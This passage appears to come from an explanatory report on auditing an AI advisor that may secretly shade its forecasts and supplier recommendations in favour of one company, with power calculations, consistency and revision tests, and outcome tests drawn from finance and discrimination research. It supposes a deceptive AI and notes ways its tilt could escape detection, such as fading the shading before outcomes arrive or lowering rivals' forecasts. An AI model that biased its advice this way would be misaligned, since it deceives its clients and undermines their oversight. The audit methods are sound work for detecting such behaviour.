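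In practice the auditor won't have the honest forecasts and may have to use a market price instead. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated that, if an AI's forecasts typically differ from the market's by 15 points, detecting a score advantage of 0.02 takes 348 forecasts and detecting one of 0.005 takes 5,567. By the same formula, detecting the 0.0025 that shading adds would take about 22,000. The auditor would also need to know how the advisor compared with the market before the shading began. These numbers are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and needs about a fifth fewer forecasts than a two-sided test. An auditor who is sure in advance that any shading would be upwards could also use a one-sided signed-error test, which would reduce the 785 to about 618.

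Real records can be much smaller. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether language models forecast better after deliberating, using the 202 questions of a Metaculus tournament. It measured accuracy by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Across the four set-ups, the smallest change in log loss that the study could detect with 80% power ranged from 0.023 to 0.061. If the true probability of each event were 50%, shading all 202 forecasts by 5 percentage points would raise log loss by only about 0.005. A signed-error test on the same number of forecasts could detect shading of about 10 points, but only if the advisor shaded every forecast.

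### Correlated outcomes

All the numbers so far are valid only if the outcomes are independent. In a real log, one court ruling might settle 20 questions about the same company, or a rise in interest rates might delay 20 of its projects. An honest advisor who failed to foresee the ruling would be wrong 20 times in the same direction.

Suppose that the forecasts fall into clusters of *m* and that any two errors in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a cluster's total error has two parts. The individual variances add up to *m*σ², and the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs each add ρσ². Dividing the total by *m*σ², the variance that independent errors would have, gives:

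design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965, according to a UN Statistics Division survey handbook. It is the ratio of an estimate's actual variance to the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. In *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) derived his formula for this ratio from a statistical model and showed that it can serve as a cautious estimate.

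Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would carry as much information. With clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The company's 800 forecasts are then worth only about 276 independent ones, and the power to detect 5 points of shading falls from 81% to 38%. To get back to 80%, the auditor would need nearly 2,300 forecasts. Other combinations of cluster size and correlation give these results for the same 800 forecasts:

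| Cluster size | Number of clusters | Correlation | Effective sample size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | none | 800 | 81% |
| 5 | 160 | 0.1 | 571 | 67% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.02 | 580 | 67% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.1 | 276 | 38% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.3 | 119 | 19% |
| 100 | 8 | 0.1 | 73 | 14% |

Adding questions about the same event soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.1, a cluster of such questions never provides more information than 10 independent forecasts, however many questions it contains.

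An auditor who ignores the correlation will also accuse too many honest advisors. With clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error is 1.7 times what the simple formula gives, so a test meant to flag 5% of honest advisors would flag about 25%.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect in tests of AI models. Using a set of school maths problems, Qiu drew 100 either from 100 different templates or from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

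The correlation was about 0.74 between variants of the same maths problem, but typically only 0.034 between programming tasks from the same software project. An auditor can't simply use these figures, because they describe whether a model solved related problems rather than whether its forecasts came true. But they show that guessing the correlation could easily make the estimated effective sample size several times too large or too small.

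A company whose 800 questions all depend on two or three big events is especially hard to audit, because the target records contain too few clusters to estimate how much clusters vary. Qiu's experiments included a common method that estimates this variation by resampling whole clusters. Its nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 53% of the time with two software projects, and never with one. Estimating the correlation from other data and widening the intervals to match brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. An auditor could similarly estimate the correlation from the advisor's forecasts about other companies.

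Asking several AI models the same questions doesn't solve the problem either. In Spiro's study, the errors of the three models had an average correlation of 0.77, so by Kish's formula their 1,704 forecasts would provide about as much information as 670 independent ones, not many more than the 568 from a single model. Spiro interprets the correlation as a sign of shared biases, but some of it would arise without them, because the three errors on each question are measured against the same outcome and so share the same luck.

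### Keane and Runkle on stock analysts

Real audits have reached different conclusions depending on how they treated correlated errors. Many companies' profits fall together in a recession, so one unforeseen recession can make a thousand forecasts from just before it all too high. If each pair of those errors had a correlation of 0.1, the thousand forecasts would provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones.

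Keane and Runkle (1998), in *Are Financial Analysts' Forecasts of Corporate Profits Rational?*, tested whether individual stock analysts' earnings forecasts were rational, meaning here efficient. Many earlier studies had concluded that the forecasts were too optimistic. Keane and Runkle could not reject rationality once they had allowed for two complications. First, an analyst's errors in a given period are correlated across companies in the same or similar industries. Second, companies sometimes write down their assets, which lowers reported earnings, but analysts deliberately leave these write-downs out of their forecasts.

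Keane and Runkle had reached a similar verdict on professional price forecasts eight years earlier, in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts* (1990). They gave four reasons why their result differed from most previous ones, including that their method allowed for correlated errors across forecasters. They also tested individual forecasts instead of averages, and compared them with the first published figures instead of later revisions.

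The 1998 result depended on removing companies with large write-downs as well as on allowing for correlation. Allowing for correlation widens the margin around the average error without changing the average, whereas removing those companies changes the average. Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003) argued in *Biased forecasts or biased earnings?* that removing the companies eliminated most of the extreme cases in which analysts had been far too optimistic, and with them nearly all the evidence of average optimism. In their own data on 33,548 quarterly forecasts, cutting as little as the most negative 3% of errors brought the average close to zero.

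Whether Keane and Runkle were right to exclude those companies depends on what the analysts were trying to forecast. If they were predicting earnings before write-downs, comparing their forecasts with earnings after write-downs would make honest analysts look biased. But Abarbanell and Lehavy found that companies with large write-downs and similar one-off losses tended to have extreme forecast errors even when the earnings figure left those losses out, so the excluded records may have contained genuine optimism. An auditor of AI advice faces the same choice when a few disastrous forecasts account for most of the average error, and should decide what counts as a valid outcome before looking at the results.

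Failing to reject rationality also does not show that the analysts were unbiased. The correction for correlated errors is necessary, but it reduces the effective sample size and so makes a real bias harder to detect.

### Rare, high-stakes decisions

A government or large company might ask for advice on only a few dozen important decisions. With 30 resolved forecasts at even odds, the standard error is 9.1 points, and the formula puts the smallest shading an auditor could expect to detect at 2.80 standard errors, or about 26 points. An advisor could report 65% for events that really had an even chance, and the auditor probably could not prove it.

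*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* puts the lower limit for this kind of normal approximation at about 30 records per group, so the answer is worth checking with an exact calculation. If an honest advisor gives a 76% forecast thirty times, about 23 of the events should happen. The auditor would flag the advisor if 17 or fewer happened, and would flag an honest advisor less than 2% of the time. If the true chance is 50%, 17 or fewer events will happen 82% of the time, so the exact calculation agrees with the formula.

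Shading by 5 points would be almost undetectable in such a record. The forecasts would imply 16.5 events, when 15 would be expected to occur. The test would flag the advisor between 8% and 9% of the time, compared with 5% if it were honest. At 30 decisions a year, the auditor would need 26 years to collect 785 forecasts, and the client would have replaced the model many times by then.

Important advice also often concerns unlikely disasters, where the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose the advisor wants to discourage a project and gives a 6% chance of disaster when the true chance is 1%. Using the variance of a 1% event, the formula gives a sample size of about 31 forecasts. But even if 6% were correct, 30 projects would pass without a disaster about one time in six, so a record with no disasters could not expose the exaggeration. An exact test needs about 120 forecasts.

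With so few records, finding no bias is very weak evidence that there is none. Spiro also tested whether human forecasters on Metaculus had moved towards the opinions of AI models after ChatGPT's release, using 179 questions that were open both before and after. The estimated influence was not statistically significant, but the test had only 23% power to detect an effect as large as the one estimated. Spiro suggests about 500 questions would give adequate power, but by the formula, 500 would give about 46%, and 80% power would require about 1,300.

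Clients who use the same advisor could combine their records. Twenty-six clients with 30 decisions each would have 780 forecasts, almost enough to detect 5 points of shading. This works only if the advisor shades its advice to all of them in the same direction. If it favours one company only when advising a single ministry, the other 25 clients' forecasts are unshaded, and including them makes the shading harder to detect.

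## Tests that do not wait for outcomes

An auditor who compares advice with outcomes needs hundreds of records, mainly to average out luck. The auditor can avoid much of that luck by comparing a forecast with the advisor's later forecasts of the same event, its answers to related questions, or someone else's forecast. These comparisons can give an earlier warning than outcomes do, but they are weaker evidence about who is right.

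### Revisions of the same forecast

An advisor that expects to lower its forecast next week should lower it now. Successive revisions of an efficient forecast are therefore unpredictable. If *f*ₜ is the forecast in week *t*, then, given everything known in that week:

expected value of (*f*ₜ₊₁ − *f*ₜ) = 0

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this rule into a test that needs only the forecasts themselves. Revisions should be uncorrelated with earlier revisions.

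Shading breaks the rule if it fades as the event nears. An advisor may let it fade because shading serves no purpose once the client has decided, and because a forecast that is clearly too high just before the event would attract attention. Suppose the advisor in the running example first forecasts each event six weeks ahead, adds 5 points, and then removes one point a week. Its honest belief has no tendency to rise or fall, so the published forecasts fall by an average of 5 points over the six weeks.

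The sample-size formula from the previous section also applies to this fall. If the change in honest forecasts from first to last has a standard deviation of 20 points, the auditor needs about 126 questions, compared with 785 when using outcomes. The auditor needs fewer because this test leaves out the chance variation that remains after the last forecast. If the advisor removes only half the tilt before the event, the number rises to about 500. If it keeps the full 5-point tilt to the end, this test cannot detect it.

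Forecasters with no known motive to mislead also fail Nordhaus's test. He ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of them the revisions were positively correlated. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as they would if they disliked making large, sudden changes. A forecaster who responds to news worth 10 points by moving 5 this week and 5 next week is predictable but not dishonest. Language models also break the rule, according to research summarised in *Revealed Rationality* (2026).

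The direction of the drift helps to separate the two causes. Slow updating makes forecasts drift up after good news and down after bad news, whereas upward shading that fades over time makes them drift down regardless of the news. The auditor should compare the average revision in the target context with the average elsewhere, rather than rely on the correlation between revisions. A year of mostly bad news about the company could still make an honest advisor that updates slowly appear to be shading its forecasts.

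### Belief movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives another test from the same rule. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

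Their example is a forecast that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads:

| Tosses | Forecast before, between and after | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and it falls to zero by the end.

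The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast moves from *f* to *g*, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

(*g* − *f*)² − [*f*(1 − *f*) − *g*(1 − *g*)] = (2*f* − 1)(*f* − *g*)

A rational forecaster's expected *g* is *f*, so the right side averages zero.

The same formula shows why the test is poor at detecting a steady tilt. If an advisor believes 50% but publishes 55%, and later publishes its actual belief, the expected excess movement is only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If it believes 40% but publishes 45%, the excess is −0.005. In a log with forecasts on both sides of 50%, these largely cancel. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one outcome.

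The test is more useful against an advisor that exaggerates every piece of news about a company, good or bad. This may leave the average error at zero, but it makes the forecasts move too much. In extreme cases, the forecasts on a single question are enough to detect it. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a forecast starts at 50%, rational updating would produce movement above 2.69 less than 5% of the time. A forecast would need 68 swings of 20 points each to exceed that threshold. A single series that moves too little can never prove irrational updating, because a rational forecaster may have received no news.

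Excess movement is also common without any motive. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after the researchers removed very rapid price changes. An auditor could therefore compare an advisor's excess movement on the company's questions with that advisor's usual level.

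The test works for probabilities because they have a fixed scale from 0 to 1. A forecast of next year's profit has no such scale, so the auditor would also need to know how uncertain the advisor was at each date.

### Consistency across related questions

Forecasts can contradict each other. If an advisor gives a 55% chance that a plant will get its licence by June and a 50% chance that it will get one by December, at least one figure is wrong. An auditor can look for such contradictions in the log, or the client can send extra related questions to test for them.

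Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten checks of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts, and counted a check as failed when that profit reached the level produced by giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. The table shows four of the checks, with failure rates for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on questions from forecasting sites.

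| Check | Rule | Failure rate | Correlation with Brier score, site questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

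The correlations compare forecasters with each other, so a positive figure means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The conditional probability check correlated strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions, while the negation check gave contradictory results. Part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The researchers also tested only a small range of models.

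Counting failures would miss a small tilt. If an advisor gives 55% to an event and an honest 50% to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is 0.0025, a quarter of the 0.01 threshold for failure. Averaging how far each pair's sum is above or below 100% works better. If the sums of honest pairs vary around 100% with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 126 pairs would be enough to detect an average excess of 5 points.

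An advisor that favours a company would naturally lower the chance of a refusal as it raises the chance of a licence, so the two still add up to 100%. Comparing questions inside the target context with questions outside it reveals more. Suppose three equally strong companies compete for a single licence. If the advisor adds 5 points to one company's chance and leaves the others alone, the probabilities total 105%. To hide this, it must also lower its forecasts for the rivals.

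An advisor can also become more consistent without becoming more honest. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to reconcile related forecasts from GPT-5.1 by reading the reasoning behind them. This cut consistency violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. A simpler method, which replaced the forecasts with the nearest consistent set, removed every violation but improved the score by only 2.8%. In the licence example, the simpler method takes 1.7 points from each company, which brings the total to 100% but leaves the favoured company with 3.3 of its extra 5 points.

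An advisor can pass several checks with useless forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that giving every event a 50% probability satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules. In their experiments, correcting a model's forecasts using one check made the model more consistent on that check but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks.

How often honest models fail depends on the test. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models tested did very well on two consistency measures. Those measures compared the possible outcomes of a single event, whereas Paleka and colleagues asked the model each related question separately, which probably makes consistency harder. An auditor should measure an advisor's normal inconsistency under the same conditions before treating a violation as suspicious.

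### Comparison with a reference forecaster

A reference forecaster is an independent source of forecasts on the same questions, such as a prediction market, a panel of experts or another AI model. If *f* is the advisor's published forecast, *b* its belief and *r* the reference forecast, then:

*f* − *r* = (*f* − *b*) + (*b* − *r*)

The first term is the shading and the second is honest disagreement. The outcome doesn't appear, so neither does its luck.

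Suppose honest disagreement has a standard deviation of 10 points and averages zero. The number of target forecasts needed to detect a 5-point tilt is then:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 5² ≈ 32

The test that does not wait for outcomes needs 32 forecasts, which is about two weeks of advice on the company in the running example. The outcome test needs 785 because the luck in an even-odds event has a standard deviation five times as large as the noise in the first test. Needing fewer forecasts matters most for rare, important decisions. With 30 forecasts, the smallest tilt an auditor could expect to detect is about 5 points, compared with 26 for the outcome test.

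This assumes the disagreements are independent. If the reference is wrong about the company's legal position, it might be wrong on 20 related questions at once, so the correction for clusters applies too. With clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the auditor would need about 93 forecasts.

A more serious problem is that the gap may reflect the advisor's superior knowledge. An advisor that has read the client's confidential files should disagree with a market whose traders haven't. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021) compared human stock analysts with an AI analyst trained on company disclosures and on industry and economic data. The AI predicted stock returns better than most analysts, but the humans did better where institutional knowledge was crucial, such as for companies in financial distress. An auditor who used that AI as a reference might find the largest gaps where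 the human advice was most valuable.

### Using outcomes to decide who is right

A forecast-encompassing regression tests whether the advisor's disagreements with the reference predict what happens:

*y* − *r* = α + λ(*f* − *r*) + noise

Here *y* is the outcome, 1 or 0. If λ is 1, the advisor's disagreements are fully informative. If λ is 0, the client should ignore them and follow the reference. The intercept α picks up a constant tilt. In the target context, where the advisor is on average 5 points above the reference, the regression separates these cases:

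| Situation | α | λ |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor knows more and reports honestly | 0 | 1 |
| The advisor knows more but adds 5 points | −5 points | 1 |
| The reference is right and the advisor's disagreements are uninformative | 0 | 0 |

In the second case the advisor is both useful and biased, so the client should subtract 5 points from the advisor's forecasts about the company rather than replace the advisor with the reference.

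Fair and Shiller's *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts* uses a closely related regression to compare economic forecasts from a professional survey, two commercial services and several statistical models. Such regressions test whether one forecast contains information that another lacks. Comparing accuracy scores can't show this, because a less accurate forecast may still contain useful information that the better one omits.

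Once the test uses outcomes again, it is also subject to their randomness. If the standard deviation of honest disagreement is 10 points, detecting an intercept of −5 points with the usual 80% power takes about 980 resolved forecasts. The simple mean-error test needs only 785, because it doesn't also have to estimate λ. An auditor can therefore use the reference to find out within weeks that the company's questions deserve attention, but may need more than a year to rule out superior knowledge.

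### A machine-learning benchmark for earnings forecasts

van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, built a reference for stock analysts' forecasts of earnings per share. They used a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts companies into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether last year's earnings were above a certain level, and predicts the average earnings of the group. The forest had 2,000 trees. Its inputs were company accounts, share prices, economic data and the analysts' own forecasts.

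For most horizons, the researchers trained the forest on the latest year of data and forecast earnings that were still unknown. The table covers American companies from 1986 to 2019, with over a million forecasts at each horizon. Positive averages mean the forecasts were too high.

| Horizon | Analysts' average forecast minus actual | Machine's average forecast minus actual | Analysts' mean squared error | Machine's mean squared error |
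|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $0.028 | $0.000 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Two quarters | $0.053 | −$0.001 | 0.102 | 0.094 |
| Three quarters | $0.072 | $0.002 | 0.132 | 0.121 |
| One year | $0.154 | $0.027 | 0.686 | 0.670 |
| Two years | $0.384 | −$0.004 | 2.009 | 1.897 |

The analysts were too optimistic at every horizon, while the machine's average errors were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The machine was only slightly more accurate. At two years, its mean squared error was 0.112 lower than the analysts', which is less than the square of their average optimism, 0.147. Removing the average bias could therefore account for most or all of the machine's advantage at that horizon.

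The annual forecasts also show the kind of drift that a revision test is meant to detect. The excess fell from 38 cents two years ahead to 15 cents one year ahead. The researchers take no position on whether conflicts of interest or honest mistakes cause the optimism.

Their benchmark is not fully independent of the analysts, because the analysts' forecasts were its most important input. The researchers included them because analysts have private information that accounts and economic data lack. The forest learns from past outcomes how much to discount the analysts' forecasts. If analysts suddenly began to favour one company, the forest would have no earlier errors of that kind to learn from, and its own forecast would include part of the new bias.

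The researchers ranked shares by how far the analysts' forecasts exceeded the machine's. The fifth of shares with the most optimistic forecasts by this measure returned 1.46 percentage points less per month than the fifth with the least optimistic. The difference was 1.54 points after adjusting for five common risk factors, which suggested that investors had believed the analysts' exaggerations.

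Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, attribute this result to look-ahead bias, the use of information that was not available at the forecast date. When they removed it, the adjusted trading return disappeared. They also found that simple linear models forecast earnings as accurately as the random forest. Their criticism undermines the trading result and the case for using a random forest, but not the finding that analysts are optimistic on average, which comes from comparing their forecasts directly with actual earnings.

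Machine forecasts can also be biased. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) found that machine forecasts of earnings overreact to news at the two-year horizon, so they can fail the same efficiency tests as human forecasts. After good news about a company, the machine forecast might be too high, which would make an honest analyst look too pessimistic.

### Errors shared between AI models

Another AI model is often the cheapest reference, but its errors may resemble the advisor's, which can make the comparison misleading. The three older models in Spiro's study all leaned towards "yes". GPT-4o's forecasts were 12 percentage points too high on average, but they would appear only 5 points too high compared with Claude Sonnet's, and 2 points too low compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

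So two models with no known motive differed by about as much as the deliberate shading in the running example. An auditor therefore needs to compare the gap on the company's questions with the gap on other questions, not with zero. Spiro's figures imply that the differences between GPT-4o's and Claude's forecasts had a standard deviation of about 24 points. With that much variation, detecting 5 points of shading takes about 180 target forecasts instead of 32, even if the auditor knows the usual gap exactly.

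Comparing gaps doesn't reveal a bias that both models share about a company. If both learned from the same favourable publicity, both may overrate the company by 5 points, and the gap will look normal. Spiro suggests that models may make similar errors because their training data overlap and their training methods are similar.

The correlation between the models' errors is a poor measure of this danger, because much of it can come from shared luck. If two forecasters predict events with even odds and make independent misjudgements with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96. Comparing the models' average errors on groups of similar questions would be more informative. A market or a panel of people would also help as a second reference, if its forecasts don't just repeat what AI models say.

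### Knowledge of past outcomes

If an auditor uses an AI model as the reference and asks it to forecast events that have already happened, the model may recall the outcomes instead of predicting them. Its forecasts will then seem far better informed than the advisor's. In the encompassing regression, this would push λ towards zero and make an honest, well-informed advisor look useless.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test for such memories. They gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went "up" or "down" that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They measured recall by adding the probabilities the model gave to "up" and "down". For the day in July 2020 when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999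 without seeing any news.

The researchers then checked whether the model's forecasts from news headlines worked better where recall was stronger:

return = *a* + *b*₁ × forecast + *b*₂ × recall + *b*₃ × forecast × recall + noise

A positive *b*₃ indicates that memory is helping the forecasts. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between forecast and next-day return by about 32%. In a second application, which predicted companies' investment spending from transcripts of calls with investors, the figure was about 12%. The model's training data ended in December 2023. On later data, average recall fell almost to zero and *b*₃ was no longer significant in either application.

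Telling a model to ignore what it knows may not work. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models economic statistics for a past date and told them to use no other knowledge from after an earlier cutoff. They asked for a forecast, then repeated the request with the same statistics and cutoff but changed the date to one far in the future. A model that followed the instruction would give the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the models did.

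A second version of the test moved the cutoff to the original forecast date, which can also reveal whether a model benefits from background knowledge about the past that it won't have about the future. No model passed this version either, although the results apply to the particular instructions the researchers used.

*DatedGPT* (2026) used more computation, training separate models on text up to successive dates. To measure the effect of later knowledge, it scored each year's news headlines with a model trained only on earlier text and with the latest model from the same family, then tested whether the difference between the two scores helped to predict share returns. For PIT-4B, another family of dated models, the difference added 40.1 basis points (about 0.4 percentage points) and was highly significant (*t* = 10.98). *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) describes a check for currency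 forecasts that needs less computation. It compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 over a period after GPT-3.5's training data ended.

A model with no memory of an outcome can still learn it during a test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that searches limited to earlier dates can return pages that someone updated later. The way questions are selected can also reveal their answers. One dataset contained only questions resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have been confirmed until 2036, so the answer had to be "yes". At least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had this flaw.

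The safest solution is to ask the reference model at the same time as the advisor and store both forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The client should also keep the advisor's forecast out of the material the reference model can search, because a model that copies the forecast will copy its shading.

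## Auditing recommendations

An auditor can check a forecast against what happened, but to check a recommendation, the auditor has to judge whether another option would have served the client better. For example, if an advisor recommends the more expensive of two suppliers, the client may be getting poor value or paying for reliability. The auditor needs a model of the client's interests to tell which.

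The auditor also usually lacks outcomes for the rejected options. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper on bias on the job site LinkedIn, describes the same problem in hiring, where an employer learns how well a candidate performs only by hiring them.

Suppose the client in the running example also asks the advisor to choose between suppliers' bids, and the company is one of the bidders. The auditor can look for bias in which bids the advisor chooses, in how those choices turn out, or in how its answer changes when the names on the bids change.

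### Choice models

A choice model estimates how much weight the advisor gives to each feature of an option. In a simple version, every bid gets a score:

score = *a* × log(price) + *b* × quality + δ × company

Here "company" is 1 for the company's bids and 0 for all others. The probability that the advisor picks a bid is exp(score) for that bid, divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the bids. Economists call this a conditional logit model. If the company's bid and a rival's bid have the same price and quality, the odds that the company's bid beats the rival's are exp(δ) to 1. A δ of 0.2 gives odds of 1.22 to 1, so the company wins 55% of such contests instead of 50%.

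The model needs no outcomes, but it doesn't save as many records as one might hope, because the advisor's choices contain random variation too. If *p* is the probability that the company would win without any tilt, and the auditor already knows *a* and *b*, the number of two-bid decisions needed is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (δ² × *p*(1 − *p*))

For evenly matched bids and a δ of 0.2, this gives about 785, the same number as for a 5-point tilt in forecasts of even-odds events. If the better bid would win 90% of the time, the number rises to about 2,180, because a small tilt rarely changes a lopsided choice. Close decisions are therefore the most informative for this test, unlike in the forecast test, where even-odds events were the least informative.

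Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, fitted a model of this kind to three AI shopping agents. They built a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags. A "sponsored" tag made all three agents less likely to choose a product. If a product had a 10% chance of being chosen without the tag, the tag cut that chance to 8.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

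With roughly 3,800 choices per agent, the standard errors on these effects were about 0.07. An auditor with similar data could expect to detect a δ of about 0.2 but would probably miss a smaller one. For Claude Sonnet 4, a δ of 0.2 is equivalent to treating the favoured supplier's price as about 11% lower than it is.

The order of the list matters even more. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top row affected the choices of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 about as much as halving its price. If the company's bids tend to appear first and the record doesn't include the order, an auditor could easily mistake a bias toward the top of the list for a bias toward the company.

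An ordinary log has no random variation of this kind, so the auditor must also consider quality that the advisor could see but the log omits. If the company's bids are better in ways that the log doesn't capture, an honest advisor will seem biased towards it. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, simulated an online platform that ranks its own products alongside others and knows something about quality that the researcher does not. Regressing the ranks on the recorded features and an indicator for the platform's own products gave the right answer about bias in 78% of simulations, but in only 13% of those where the platform had no bias. The simulations included strong correlations between ownership and hidden quality, so an auditor won't always face error rates this high.

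Matching is an alternative to putting every feature into one equation. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, compared search results that met the same requirements in a user's request but came from different websites. They showed each list in every rotation, so each item appeared once at each position, and then rated each website by how often its items won.

They also measured how often an agent chose an item that met one requirement fewer than the alternative. When the agent chose only one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a website it preferred and the better one came from a website it tended to avoid. When the websites were reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. Nobody had planted these preferences, but the measure would work equally well for a planted one, and the client can use it to see how much a preference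 lowers the quality of the agent's choices.

### The outcome test

In his work on discrimination, the economist Gary Becker proposed a way to test for bias when the records leave out differences in quality. Comparing how often a bank lends to two groups is misleading if the groups differ in creditworthiness, so Becker suggested comparing how often approved borrowers repay. If minority borrowers repay more often than others, the bank may be approving only exceptionally safe applicants from that minority.

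The outcome test for advice checks whether the options an advisor favours turn out worse than the others it recommends. If the advisor holds one company's bids to a lower standard, the bids it recommends from that company should fail more often than its other recommended bids. The auditor doesn't need to know everything the advisor knew about the bids' quality, because the outcomes reflect that quality.

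One of Reimers and Waldfogel's platform case studies was Amazon's daily page of about 50 discounted ebooks, some of which Amazon publishes itself. After controlling for recorded features such as reviews and past sales, Amazon's own books ranked 23.6% better than other books. At the same rank and price, they sold 50% fewer copies. Both results suggest favouritism, though the researchers had to infer sales from Amazon's sales rankings, which may be less accurate for Amazon's own books.

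On Spotify, the two methods gave opposite results. Songs from major record labels ranked 1.2 places higher than their recorded features would predict, which suggests favouritism. But at the same rank they attracted about 44% more streams, which suggests that Spotify ranked them too low. In the simulations, the outcome test was right 98% of the time, so it is probably the better method when outcomes exist.

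### Why average outcomes can mislead

The outcome test should compare marginal cases, the options that only just met the advisor's standard. Average outcomes also depend on how many options were far above that standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example from policing. In it, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and the police search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and those of black drivers 50% of the time. Comparing these average success rates would suggest bias against black drivers, although the police apply the same standard to everyone.

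The error can also hide a real bias. Suppose the advisor judges each bid separately and requires a 60% chance that the project will succeed before recommending most suppliers, but only a 50% chance before recommending the company.

| Chance of success | Company's bids | Other suppliers' bids |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100, all recommended | 50, all recommended |
| 65% | None | 50, all recommended |
| 55% | 20, all recommended | 50, all rejected |
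| Average success of recommended bids | 88% | 80% |

The advisor is more lenient with the company than with other bidders. Comparing the weakest bids it recommends would show this double standard, since the company's succeed 55% of the time and other bidders' succeed 65% of the time. The advisor seems stricter with the company because the company's recommended bids do better on average, but that is because the company submits more excellent bids.

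To distinguish 55% from 65% with 80% power, this comparison needs about 373 marginal bids on each side. Only a sixth of the company's recommended bids are marginal, so the auditor would need about 2,240 recommendations in the company's favour.

The auditor also has to identify the marginal bids. The advisor may have given each bid a score, but a dishonest advisor can inflate the company's scores. A ranked list is more useful, because the advisor treated two options at the same rank as equally good. This is why the ebook comparison above held rank fixed.

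Simoiu and colleagues developed another solution, the threshold test, which estimates the standards themselves. It models how risk varies within each group and finds the standards that best explain both how often the police search and how often those searches find something. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by 100 North Carolina police departments and found that the simple outcome test can give misleading results in practice.

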